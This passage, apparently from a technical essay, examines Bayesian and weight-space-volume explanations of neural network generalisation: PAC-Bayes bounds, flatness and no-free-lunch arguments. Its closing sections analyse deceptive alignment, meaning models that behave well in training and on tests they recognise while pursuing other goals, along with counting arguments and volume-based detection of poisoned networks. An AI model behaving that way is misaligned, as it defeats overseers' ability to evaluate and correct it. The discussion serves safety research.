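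Experiments on rank-one 5 × 5 matrices, with 15 measurements, agreed with both theorems. As a two-layer network got wider, guess and check came to generalise no better than a random draw, while gradient descent generalised well at every width. In a network of width five, adding layers, up to ten, brought guess and check closer to gradient descent. The same trends appeared with leaky ReLU, which the theorems don't cover.

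Peleg and Hein's random image classifiers, by contrast, didn't get worse with width. The matrix problem corresponds to a network whose inputs each have a single 1 in a different position. Antisymmetric activations make the outputs of a very wide random network uncorrelated for such inputs. With ReLU, the correlation after one hidden layer would be 1/π, or about 0.32, and real images also resemble each other, so training labels can still carry information about new images when the network is very wide. The theorem disproves the volume hypothesis as a general rule about wide networks, but it doesn't imply that wide image classifiers will fail.

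### Measuring the volume around a trained network

For networks too large for guess and check, we can start from the trained weights and measure how far they can move before the network's behaviour changes. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, did this for networks with up to 31 million weights. They moved the weights in random directions until the output probabilities differed from the original by a set amount. They then used the distances to estimate the prior probability of the surrounding region, which they call the local volume.

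In n dimensions, a direction contributes to the volume in proportion to its length raised to the power n, so a few very long directions make up nearly all the volume. Random sampling almost always misses them, and the simple estimate is therefore typically millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose improved it by favouring directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly, which they identified from statistics that the Adam optimiser already keeps. Since the method rarely overestimates by much, they treat larger estimates as more accurate, but they don't know how close the estimates are to the true volume.

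For Pythia 31M, a small language model, researchers estimated that random weights would land in the region around the trained network with a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000. The prior probability of the model's function is higher, because other regions of weight space can express the same function. For instance, reordering 1,000 hidden units gives about 10²⁵⁶⁸ equivalent settings, but counting them all would lower the exponent of 360 million by only about 2,568.

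The volume hypothesis concerns relative volumes, so Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image networks with 3.4 million weights each. They trained one normally on CIFAR-10 and "poisoned" the other by rewarding it for mistakes on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network generalised worse and ended with a smaller local volume. Its volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training and fell below it after about 30,000 steps. Around the same time, the losses on the validation images and on the separate "poison" set diverged sharply.

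This result agrees with the volume hypothesis, but it doesn't show that volume determines what SGD finds, because an optimiser could prefer good networks for another reason and produce the same result. Scherlis and Belrose think SGD probably doesn't sample exactly from the posterior. They favour a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which SGD reaches separate low-loss regions in proportion to their volumes but doesn't sample fairly within each one. They suggest testing this by measuring the set of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour.

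Random guessing can work on a large model if it starts near trained weights. *Iterative RandOpt* adds random noise to the weights of OLMo-3-7B, a pretrained language model, and keeps the versions that do best on a task. It combines these by majority vote, distils them into one model and repeats the process. The resulting model scored 92.9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and beat standard reinforcement-learning methods given the same amount of computing. But earlier training had already found the region being searched, so this doesn't test whether a random network would generalise.

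### When the choice of search matters

Given the bound (1 − ε)^m / p₀, guess and check should be enough once m is well above ln(1/p₀)/ε, because nearly all the weights that fit the data then have an error below ε. Any search that doesn't seek out the exceptions will generalise well. This makes the Bayesian picture more plausible when a compact network can express the target and there is plenty of data, which may be why SGD and the Gaussian process had such similar errors on 10,000 MNIST images.

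With less data, functions that generalise well and functions that generalise badly can both have a sizeable share of the posterior, and the optimiser's bias affects the result. In the experiments with 16 images, gradient descent clearly improved generalisation, and the benefit of width came from it. In very wide matrix factorisation, the prior gives almost no information about the unmeasured part of the matrix, so low error has to come from how gradient descent is set up and run. Nobody can run guess and check on training sets of ordinary size, so nobody has measured how quickly SGD's advantage shrinks between 16 and 10,000 images.

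## Whether the explanation is circular

Even if gradient descent followed the Bayesian posterior exactly, a critic could object that the account assumes what it sets out to explain. The training factor, (1 − ε(f))^m / Z(m), depends on each function's generalisation error. Functions with low error fit more training sets by definition, so training raises their probability on average, whatever the prior.

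The ratio of two functions' factors depends only on their errors and on m. It is the same for a neural network, a decision tree or a table of random labels, as long as the learner discards the functions that fail on the training set and rescales the rest. The factor therefore can't explain why neural networks generalise when some other learners don't.

A uniform prior over the 2¹²⁸ functions of seven bits illustrates the problem. The table shows the average results after training on 64 of the 128 inputs.

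| Mistakes on all 128 inputs | Training factor | Group's share of the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 16 | about 10¹⁴ | 0.003% |
| 32 | 2.3 × 10⁷ | 9.9% |

The perfect function gains about 800 billion times as much as a function with 32 mistakes. But so many functions have about 32 mistakes that they still dominate the posterior, and a function that makes 32 mistakes on the training set is wrong on half of the unseen inputs. Training leaves the average error on unseen inputs at 50 per cent.

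An uneven prior isn't enough either. Suppose we take a network that generalises well on simple functions, fix a random string of 128 labels, and flip the network's output on every input where the string has a 1. The scrambled network has the same weights and the same list of prior probabilities, but those probabilities now belong to different functions. Learning a simple target with the scrambled network is equivalent to learning a random-looking target with the original, so the scrambled network does about as badly as guessing. The training factor has the same formula in both cases. We still need to explain why an ordinary network's prior gives enough probability to functions that suit real data.

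### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems formalise the earlier point that no learner beats chance on inputs outside the training set when we average over all possible targets. The theorems are closely associated with David Wolpert, who argued that researchers should judge learners by their off-training-set error rather than the usual generalisation error, which also counts inputs the learner has already seen.

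This criticism matters for exhaustive learning, to which Wolpert objected. In the learning curves of Schwartz and colleagues, each function's error includes its mistakes on inputs that later appear in the training set, so the curve can fall through memorisation alone. With the uniform prior, the error over all 128 inputs halves to 25 per cent after 64 examples, although the learner still does no better than chance on the other 64.

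As the section on the training factor showed, off-training-set error and overall error are practically equal for photographs, but in the seven-bit system the off-training-set error is twice the overall error after 64 examples. Counting inputs from the training set can therefore badly distort the results for small Boolean systems, but it can't explain the accuracy of image classifiers.

One of Wolpert's theorems shows that, without assumptions about the target, a small training error doesn't guarantee a small off-training-set error. In *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, Baxter (1999) showed that the theorem applies only if the training and test distributions don't overlap, and argued that this situation has little relevance to machine learning.

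When the training and test sets come from the same distribution, a small training error can guarantee a small test error. If a learner has only 1,000 functions to choose from and one of them fits 1,000 random examples, the classical bound limits its error to about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because such a learner can't fit most targets. A large network can fit any labels, so its training error alone gives no such guarantee.

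Grossman, Knill and Wolpert showed in *Off-Training-Set Error for the Gibbs and the Bayes Optimal Generalizers* that a Bayesian learner's off-training-set error can increase with more training data if some inputs are more common than others, although the expected error never increases under uniform sampling.

For example, suppose that one input accounts for 90 per cent of examples and the learner already predicts its label correctly, while the labels of many rare inputs are set by fair coin tosses. The error is 5 per cent before training. After one example, which is probably the common input, the average off-training-set error is about 45 per cent. The error rises because this measure excludes the common input once it is in the training set, even though the learner's predictions have not got worse.

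### Structured data and a measurable prior

Defenders of the Bayesian account don't need a learner that works for every possible labelling. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that real-world problems are far from random, so a prior biased toward simple functions helps in learning them. They add that it is still unclear which measure of complexity best captures the regularity of real data.

The explanation is not circular if researchers measure the prior without using the trained network's performance. They can do this by drawing random weights, which requires no labels. When Mingard and colleagues weakened the simplicity bias in the Boolean experiments, errors on simple targets increased. The errors might not have changed, so the experiment could have counted against the explanation.

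It is easy to give a circular version of this explanation. In their paper on flatness, Zhang and colleagues reason that because trained networks are known to generalise well, functions that generalise well must have larger priors than those that don't. This argument infers the prior from the success that the prior is supposed to explain. They call it "rather simplistic" and then test the relationship directly.

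The uniform prior is also a weak baseline. It assigns a label to each input independently, whereas most learning methods treat similar inputs similarly. A random linear classifier, for instance, often gives many inputs the same label because each weight affects all of them. Almost any method that uses the similarity between inputs will look strongly biased towards simple functions when compared with the uniform prior.

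Valle Pérez and colleagues accept part of this point, since they expect their approach to apply to other methods whose map from parameters to functions is simple. But if the preference for simplicity is that broad, it can't explain why one architecture suits a dataset better than another. To explain that, we need to measure how well a particular prior matches particular data.

### Predicting error without test labels

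The marginal likelihood P(S), the chance that random weights fit the training set, provides such a measure and doesn't depend on any test labels. The PAC-Bayes bound from the section on the training factor connects it to error on new examples:

average error ≤ 1 − exp(−[ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)]/(m − 1)).

Suppose that m = 10,000, ln(1/P(S)) = 2,000 and δ = 0.05. Then ln(2m/δ) is 12.9, the fraction is 2,012.9/9,999 = 0.2013, and the bound is 18.2 per cent. Removing the confidence term would lower the bound only to 18.1 per cent.

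A value of 2,000 would be a remarkably good match, even though it means a probability of only e^−2,000. For a fixed list of 10,000 inputs with two possible labels, the probabilities of all 2^10,000 labellings must sum to 1 under any prior. At most e^2,000 labellings, or fewer than one in 10²¹⁴¹, can therefore have a probability that high.

The bound is also compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems, because no prior can give a high P(S) to more than a tiny fraction of labellings. Under the uniform prior, every labelling has ln(1/P(S)) = 6,931, and the bound is just over 50 per cent. A low bound on real data therefore means that the network's prior matches that data well, and this match does not follow from the definition of the training factor.

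The bound covers the average error of functions drawn from the posterior, but practitioners usually train a single network. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, proved a version for a single random draw:

−ln(1 − ε(f)) < [ln(1/P(S)) + ln m + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)]/(m − 1).

With probability at least 1 − δ over training sets, the bound holds for all but a fraction γ of the posterior. In the example, the bound stays at about 18 per cent when γ is 5 per cent, and rises only to 18.4 per cent when γ is one in ten billion.

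SGD therefore doesn't have to follow the posterior closely for the bound to hold. If SGD finds each function at most a million times as often as sampling from the posterior would, then with γ = 10⁻¹⁰ the bound fails in at most one run in 10,000. The theorem gives no such guarantee if SGD specifically favors the functions for which the bound fails.

### How well the bound tracks real networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated the original bound for two networks, each trained on 10,000 images. They divided the ten classes of each dataset into two groups of five, so guessing would give an error of about 50 per cent.

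| Network | Data | Measured error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bound ranks the datasets correctly, and it rose with the error when the researchers corrupted the training labels, but it is far from precise. For the convolutional network on MNIST, it is nearly six times the measured error, and for the fully connected network on CIFAR-10, it is no better than guessing.

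The last row also shows that a network can generalise when P(S) is low. The bound of 51.8 per cent implies that ln(1/P(S)) is about 7,280, compared with 6,931 for a uniform prior. If this is right, the network's prior gave the correct training labels less probability than coin tosses would have, yet the trained network labelled two-thirds of new images correctly. However, the two values differ by only about 5 per cent, and errors in the approximation could account for that.

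Valle-Pérez and Louis extended the tests to 19 architectures and five image datasets, with over 1,000 experiments. They trained the networks to zero error on training sets of various sizes and compared the resulting learning curves with the bounds. Both the learning curves and the bounds roughly followed power laws, with similar exponents. The exponent depended mainly on the dataset, and for sufficiently large training sets the bound typically predicted which datasets would be harder.

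The bound also tracked several changes in architecture. On 1,000 images of handwritten Japanese characters, it correctly ranked three versions of a convolutional network. The version with average pooling, which takes the mean of neighbouring values, did best. The version with max pooling, which keeps the largest value, came second, and the version without pooling came last. On 10,000 MNIST images, the bound closely followed the change in error as the researchers added layers. Among more advanced networks trained on 15,000 images, those with smaller bounds generally had lower error, but the differences between these networks were small. The researchers couldn't tell whether the remaining mismatches came from SGD or from their approximation of P(S).

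The bound can't capture the effect of the optimiser, because P(S) is the same for every optimiser. As calculated, it also can't capture the effect of width, because the Gaussian process assumes infinitely wide layers. Valle-Pérez and Louis suggest that a calculation for finite networks might fix this. Peleg and Hein's results give some reason to doubt that, because P(S) for their small training sets barely changed with width, while networks trained by SGD improved as they got wider.

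### Why the bound works

Each new training example multiplies P(S) by the fraction of the surviving prior probability that labels it correctly. When errors are small and vary little between inputs, each example adds roughly the current average error to ln(1/P(S)). Dividing ln(1/P(S)) by m therefore gives roughly the mean of the errors at all the earlier training-set sizes.

If the error follows bm^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, this mean approaches

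bm^(−α)/(1 − α).

Valle-Pérez and Louis use this argument to prove that the bound falls at the same rate as the true error for large m. With α = 0.5, the bound would be twice the error. The ratio can be larger if the learner is nearly always wrong about a few inputs, because each confident mistake reduces P(S) by a large factor.

This derivation weakens the sense in which P(S) explains generalisation. ln(1/P(S)) measures how well the functions that fit the earlier training labels predicted each new one, so it already includes a series of tests on new examples. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite a formal equivalence between the marginal likelihood and cross-validation, which tests a model on parts of the data held back from training. A high P(S) is good evidence that a prior suits a dataset, but we can't tell from it which property of the network or the data makes the two match.

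### Flatness and the prior of a single function

A common rival explanation is that SGD finds flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights hardly raise it. Zhang and colleagues compared flatness with the prior P(f) of the function a network learns. They measured sharpness by searching a small box around the trained weights for the largest increase in loss, and defined flatness as the inverse of sharpness. They estimated P(f) with the Gaussian-process approximation.

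To get networks with a wide range of test errors, the researchers added mislabelled images to training sets of 500 correctly labelled MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and cats. The networks still fitted all the correctly labelled training images but generalised worse as the number of mislabelled ones grew. The logarithm of P(f) correlated closely with test accuracy, while flatness correlated much more loosely.

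For a fully connected network, switching the optimiser to Adam or to Entropy-SGD, which explicitly favours flat regions, broke the link between flatness and accuracy. The link between P(f) and accuracy was almost unchanged. For a 50-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, Adam weakened the link between flatness and accuracy less.

Flatness can also change when the function doesn't. In one run, the network reached zero training error after 140 epochs. After that, the prior of its function stayed the same while the loss kept falling and the weights moved to flatter regions. At epoch 639, the researchers multiplied one layer's weights by 5.9 and divided the next layer's by the same number, which left the labels unchanged but made the sharpness jump. The steep gradients briefly pushed the network away from zero training error before it returned to nearly the same function.

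In these results, P(f) is a better predictor than this measure of flatness. But the mislabelled images produce functions much worse than ordinary training would find, so the experiment mainly shows that P(f) can separate good functions from very bad ones. It gives less evidence about whether P(f) can predict differences of a percentage point or two.

The theory for individual functions is also weaker than for P(S). With probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits the training set satisfies

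ε(f) ≤ [ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)]/m.

This bound can be very loose, because P(f) is at most P(S) and usually far smaller. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the close correlation they found still lacks a proper theoretical explanation.

### When a higher marginal likelihood means worse predictions

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argue that researchers often wrongly use P(S) to judge how well a model will generalise. P(S) measures how likely the prior was to generate the training labels, whereas generalisation depends on how well the posterior predicts new ones. A poor prior can lead to an excellent posterior if the data quickly eliminate its bad functions.

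Two hypothetical priors illustrate this. Under prior A, every function has 10 per cent error. Under prior B, a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the probability belongs to functions with 1 per cent error, and the rest to functions at chance level. If the functions make mistakes on unrelated inputs, then under each prior P(S) is nearly the same for every training set of a given size.

| Examples | Prior | ln(1/P(S)) | Bound | Actual average error |
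|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | A | 21.1 | 14.0% | 10% |
| 200 | B | 71.3 | 33.2% | 1% |
| 1,000 | A | 105.4 | 11.0% | 10% |
| 1,000 | B | 79.4 | 8.6% | 1% |

At 200 examples, A's P(S) is more than 10²¹ times B's, although B is already ten times as accurate. Both bounds are correct, but comparing them puts the priors in the wrong order. B's early failures keep its P(S) below A's until about 727 examples, long after its bad functions have disappeared from the posterior.

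Lotfi and colleagues report that the marginal likelihood can be negatively correlated with the accuracy of trained architectures, and that choosing a model's settings to maximise the marginal likelihood can cause underfitting or overfitting. They accept that it is connected to PAC-Bayes bounds, but deny that this justifies using it to choose between models. They consider it well suited to comparing fixed hypotheses, such as rival explanations of Mercury's orbit, by how well each predicted the data in advance.

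Lotfi and colleagues propose a partial remedy, the conditional marginal likelihood, which lets the model learn from some of the data first and scores it only on the rest. In our example, the model could learn from the first 120 data points and be scored on the next 80. Prior A would then have about a 0.02 per cent chance of labelling all 80 correctly, compared with 45 per cent for prior B. Lotfi and colleagues found that this measure agreed better with generalisation.

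Shared learning-curve exponents may explain why a better bound still usually went with a lower error in the Oxford results. If two architectures improve at the same rate, the one with fewer errors early on also has fewer later, so the average over earlier errors ranks them correctly. The ranking can fail when learning curves cross, as they do for A and B. The approximations also differ. Lotfi and colleagues criticise the Laplace approximation, which estimates P(S) from the region around one trained solution, while the Oxford group uses a Gaussian process to cover all the functions that fit.

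The bound therefore still holds, but the criticism limits what we can conclude from it. A high P(S) guarantees a low error, but the error can also be low when P(S) is low. The criticism also undermines any attempt to explain small differences between architectures by their marginal likelihoods alone.

### Singular learning theory and the same objection

Singular learning theory doesn't avoid the circularity. Its learning coefficient depends on how much prior probability lies close to the best weights for a particular task. The scrambled network has the same weight space as the original, but its flip string changes which weights are best for each task. A low coefficient on real data is therefore another fact about how well the network matches the task, and it also needs an explanation.

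The Oxford account includes the further claim that functions with large priors are usually simple, which is false for the scrambled network. The theory behind the simplicity bound explains the difference, because it applies only when the map from weights to functions has a short description. An ordinary network's map has one, but describing the scrambled network's map takes an extra 128 random bits, as many as it takes to describe a typical function of seven input bits.

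This partly explains, without circularity, why networks favour simple functions. The match also depends on so many real tasks having simple solutions, a property of the data that neither theory derives.

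## Functions that fit the data equally well but differ elsewhere

Two functions f and g with the same error on the training distribution have the same training factor for every m. Their average posterior probabilities therefore keep the ratio they started with:

t(f,m)P(f) / (t(g,m)P(g)) = P(f)/P(g).

If two functions both have zero error on a data source, the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays exactly the same however many more examples are drawn from it, because both fit every training set. If they err equally often but on different inputs, a particular training set can rule out one and not the other, but on average neither gains an advantage.

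Functions with zero error on the training distribution can differ on inputs outside it, provided that we define the functions on those inputs too. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, gives the example of a network that learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. A rule based on colour and a rule based on shape both label every training example correctly, but they give opposite answers if someone swaps the colours. According to Hubinger, networks always learn the colour rule. In the Bayesian picture, this means that the colour rule has a much larger prior probability, and more examples with the original colours would not make the shape rule more probable relative to it.

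### Examples that separate the two functions

An example can change the relative odds of two functions only if their errors on it differ. Suppose an unwanted function starts out 1,000 times as probable as the one we want, and we add a new kind of example that the wanted function always labels correctly and the unwanted one mislabels 1 per cent of the time. By the catch-up formula from the section on the training factor, the two become equally probable after about 690 new examples. If the unwanted function mislabelled half of the new examples, ten would be enough. If it mislabelled 1 per cent of them but they made up only 2 per cent of the training set, its overall error would be 0.02 per cent, and the two functions would become equally probable after about 34,500 training examples.

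On any one training set, a single unwanted function keeps its full thousandfold lead until it mislabels an example, which takes about 100 new examples on average. The 690 figure better describes a large group of unwanted functions that fail on different inputs, since no one example can rule them all out.

### Shortcuts in trained networks

In a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to play a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand edge of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. According to a comment on Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem.

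The arithmetic above suggests that so few episodes sufficed because the rule "go right" often fails when the coin is somewhere else. The arithmetic applies only loosely, because the agent learned from rewards and its actions affected what it saw. Still, a huge number of other rules would have fitted both kinds of episode, and the agent learned the intended one, so its training must have favoured that rule over most of the alternatives.

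Hubinger describes a study, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, in which researchers separately fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT on the same data. The resulting models performed almost identically on some tests and very differently on others.

Hubinger takes this as evidence that the outcome depends on the path training takes. But drawing functions from a Bayesian posterior would also give varied results if several functions that fit the data equally well had similar prior probabilities. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to compare each function's prior probability with how often training finds it. Mingard and colleagues made such comparisons, but their test images came from the same source as their training images, so the results don't cover differences on other kinds of image.

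### Better solutions that occupy less weight space

Functions with different test errors can fit a small training set equally well, because it has too few examples to separate them. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) studied this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* by training networks on different amounts of data and comparing them on the smallest set. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, and it labels 97.7 per cent of test images correctly. A network trained on only 60 images labels 67.5 per cent correctly.

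The researchers estimated the local volume around each solution by measuring how far they could move in 500 random directions before the training loss reached a set limit. On the 60 images, the more accurate network occupied a much smaller region than the less accurate one. The same pattern held on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at every training-set size they tried. Training reached the solution with the larger region, and the better solution's region became the largest only after extra data had shrunk the others.

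This agrees with the Bayesian account, but it also shows that a larger region doesn't necessarily mean a better function. The poisoned networks in earlier experiments had small regions and generalised badly, but the best networks here also have small regions.

Fan and colleagues found exceptions on two other tasks, separating the arms of a spiral and doing arithmetic modulo 97. With enough data, training sometimes produced solutions whose regions were smaller than those of the alternatives. The researchers suggest that many small regions could together outweigh a few large ones. This is consistent with their measurements, which cover only what straight lines from a single weight setting can reach, whereas P(f) includes every setting that expresses f.

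Another modular arithmetic result is harder to reconcile with sampling by volume. When the researchers extended training from 500 to 5,000 epochs, the training loss barely changed, but test accuracy rose dramatically while the region around the weights steadily shrank. If both the early and the late functions fit the data, sampling in proportion to volume does not explain why training moved from one to the other. Either the late function has many other regions that the method missed, or continued training favours something besides volume.

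### An error bound that allows the inputs to change

Most of the results so far assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training set. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a bound that doesn't need this assumption. It concerns an ideal Bayesian learner that predicts a sequence of N two-way labels and updates after each one. The loss on a label is −log₂ of the probability that the learner gave it. For any reference network, chosen from those the learner considers, the expected losses satisfy

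learner's total loss ≤ C + Nτ + reference network's total loss.

τ is a tolerance that we can choose freely. C is −log₂ of the prior probability that a network's log-probabilities stay within τ of the reference network's on every possible input.

The proof is short:

1. The probability that the learner gives to the whole sequence of labels is the average, over the prior, of the probabilities that individual networks give it.
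2. Networks close to the reference hold a share 2^(−C) of the prior, and each gives the sequence at least 2^(−Nτ) times the reference network's probability.
3. Leaving all other networks out of the average can only lower it, so taking logarithms gives the bound.

None of these steps depends on where the inputs come from. The derivation assumes exact Bayesian updating and a uniform prior over a bounded region of weight space, though Bushnaq notes that it also works for other priors, such as Gaussian ones. The bound is useful only if some reference network with a reasonable share of the prior predicts well both before and after the change.

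The bound also applies only while the learner keeps updating. In the example with the thousandfold lead, the learner incurs a loss of log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits, on the first new input that the unwanted function mislabels. The correct label then eliminates that function, and the learner makes no further mistakes. But if engineers stop updating the network before the new inputs arrive, a network that has learned the unwanted function will go on mislabelling 1 per cent of them.

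Nobody knows how large C is for real networks. Bushnaq suggests it would presumably be smaller than the corresponding quantity in singular learning theory, which requires a close match only on average over the training distribution. But C should be larger if the reference network is correct, because requiring a match on every input leaves fewer acceptable weight settings. Excluding inputs that will never occur, such as extremely bright images, could reduce C.

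### Counting models that only appear to behave well

A dispute about deceptive alignment also centers on functions that fit the training data equally well. Deceptive alignment is a hypothetical situation in which an AI system behaves as its developers want during training because doing so serves some other goal, which it pursues later. If such a system gives the same outputs in training as one with the intended goal, the training data can't be used to tell them apart. Hubinger therefore argues that which one training produces depends on the biases of the training process, and cites work by Mingard and colleagues as evidence that the path taken by gradient descent matters little.

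Hubinger imagines a model with knowledge about the world, a procedure for planning, and an objective. Any highly capable model needs the first two. An aligned model must also specify the developers' objective, or something that reliably points to it, which could take a lot of information. A deceptive model could have almost any long-term objective, so there are more deceptive models, and the simplest of them is simpler than the simplest aligned one. However, a deceptive model needs extra computation to work out that it should cooperate for now. Hubinger doubts that training favours fast computation strongly enough for this to matter.

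Joe Carlsmith discusses similar arguments in *Scheming AIs* (2023). In one example, developers reward a model for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. A model that wants as many coins as possible over all time might earn the same reward, because nothing that happens after ten minutes affects its training.

Carlsmith doubts we can conclude that training will probably produce a deceptive model just because deceptive models outnumber non-deceptive ones among those that would perform well. That inference assumes training is equally likely to produce each model. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a person who prefers Mexican food may still choose a Mexican restaurant. Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls a "hazy counting argument". Because many different goals could lead to deception, he thinks we should take the possibility seriously unless we have good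 reason to think training avoids it.

Hubinger measures the imbalance in favour of deception in bits, each of which doubles the odds of deception, and says 10 bits might be manageable but 10,000 would be much worse. Carlsmith considers a hypothetical lead of 100 bits and notes that 100 training steps could overcome it if each one halved the odds. The catch-up formula gives the number of new examples needed for the wanted behaviour to become as likely as the unwanted behaviour.

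| Lead of the unwanted behaviour | Errs on 1% of new examples | Errs on 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits (about 1,000 to 1) | 690 | 10 |
| 100 bits | 6,900 | 100 |
| 10,000 bits | 690,000 | 10,000 |

These numbers assume examples on which the deceptive model misbehaves. Hubinger expects that researchers could build such tests for early deceptive models, but that more capable models would recognise the tests and pass them. Training would then have no errors to penalise, so more examples would not reduce the lead. Carlsmith's 100 steps also depend on some difference that training can act on, such as the extra computation that deception requires.

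### From counting functions to measuring the prior

Belrose and Pope object that the same style of argument predicts that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and a function that fits the training problems can give any of 19,999 possible sums as its answer to each of the others. Nearly all such functions are useless on new problems, yet the trained network generalised. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't infer what training will produce from the number of possible outcomes, and put the probability of deception arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

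In the discussion that followed, Hubinger agreed that counting functions gives the wrong answer, but replied that the argument should count weight settings instead. Suppose a simplified network has 1,000 binary weights and expressing a general rule fixes 100 of them, so that 2^900 settings express the rule. Memorising the training labels might fix 500 weights and leave the other 500 to determine the answers to all other inputs. This allows up to 2^500 different memorising functions, but only 2^500 settings express them in total. The single rule is therefore 2^400 times as probable as all the memorising functions together.

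Weighting each setting by its probability at the start of training turns this count into P(f). One of the essay's authors accepted that measure but said an argument based on it was no longer a counting argument, because it doesn't assume all outcomes are equally likely. Carlsmith had also noted that an infinite space of goals needs a measure rather than a count. The disagreement is then about how large P(f) is, although the counting argument is still discussed in its general form. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes it as the inference that, if Xs greatly outnumber Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. A sufficiently uneven prior would be such a reason.

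If training follows the posterior, people who expect deception need to show that functions which behave well only in training have a larger total prior probability than functions which behave well throughout, and Belrose and Pope need to show the reverse. The success of ordinary networks on test data doesn't settle which is larger, because a deceptive model would also do well on a test that resembles its training. Belrose and Pope also argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas deception requires behaviour to change greatly in response to subtle cues. This argument does address the prior, but nobody has measured the prior for these behaviours.

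Existing measurements of the prior, such as Mingard's samples from an untrained transformer, are far removed from these behaviours. Hubinger's argument also needs simple goals and plans to have high priors, but some simple functions, such as parity, don't. Bushnaq asks whether a network's prior resembles a uniform prior over computer programs, and suspects that in general it doesn't. An attempt to prove the resemblance for transformers that write out their reasoning ran into difficulties.

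The relevant prior also depends on where training starts. Hubinger is mainly concerned about deception that arises after a language model's initial training. For that later stage, the prior would describe the functions expressed by weights near the pretrained ones, rather than by random weights.

Scherlis and Belrose hope that measuring local volume could eventually help detect hidden behaviour. In their experiments, the poisoned image network had a smaller volume than the normal network even when measured on clean training images, where the two behaved alike. This is encouraging because the method needed no examples of the bad behaviour. But their test treats an unusually small volume as a warning sign. If Hubinger is right that deceptive models are simpler than aligned ones, deceptive models would tend to have larger volumes, and the test would miss them.
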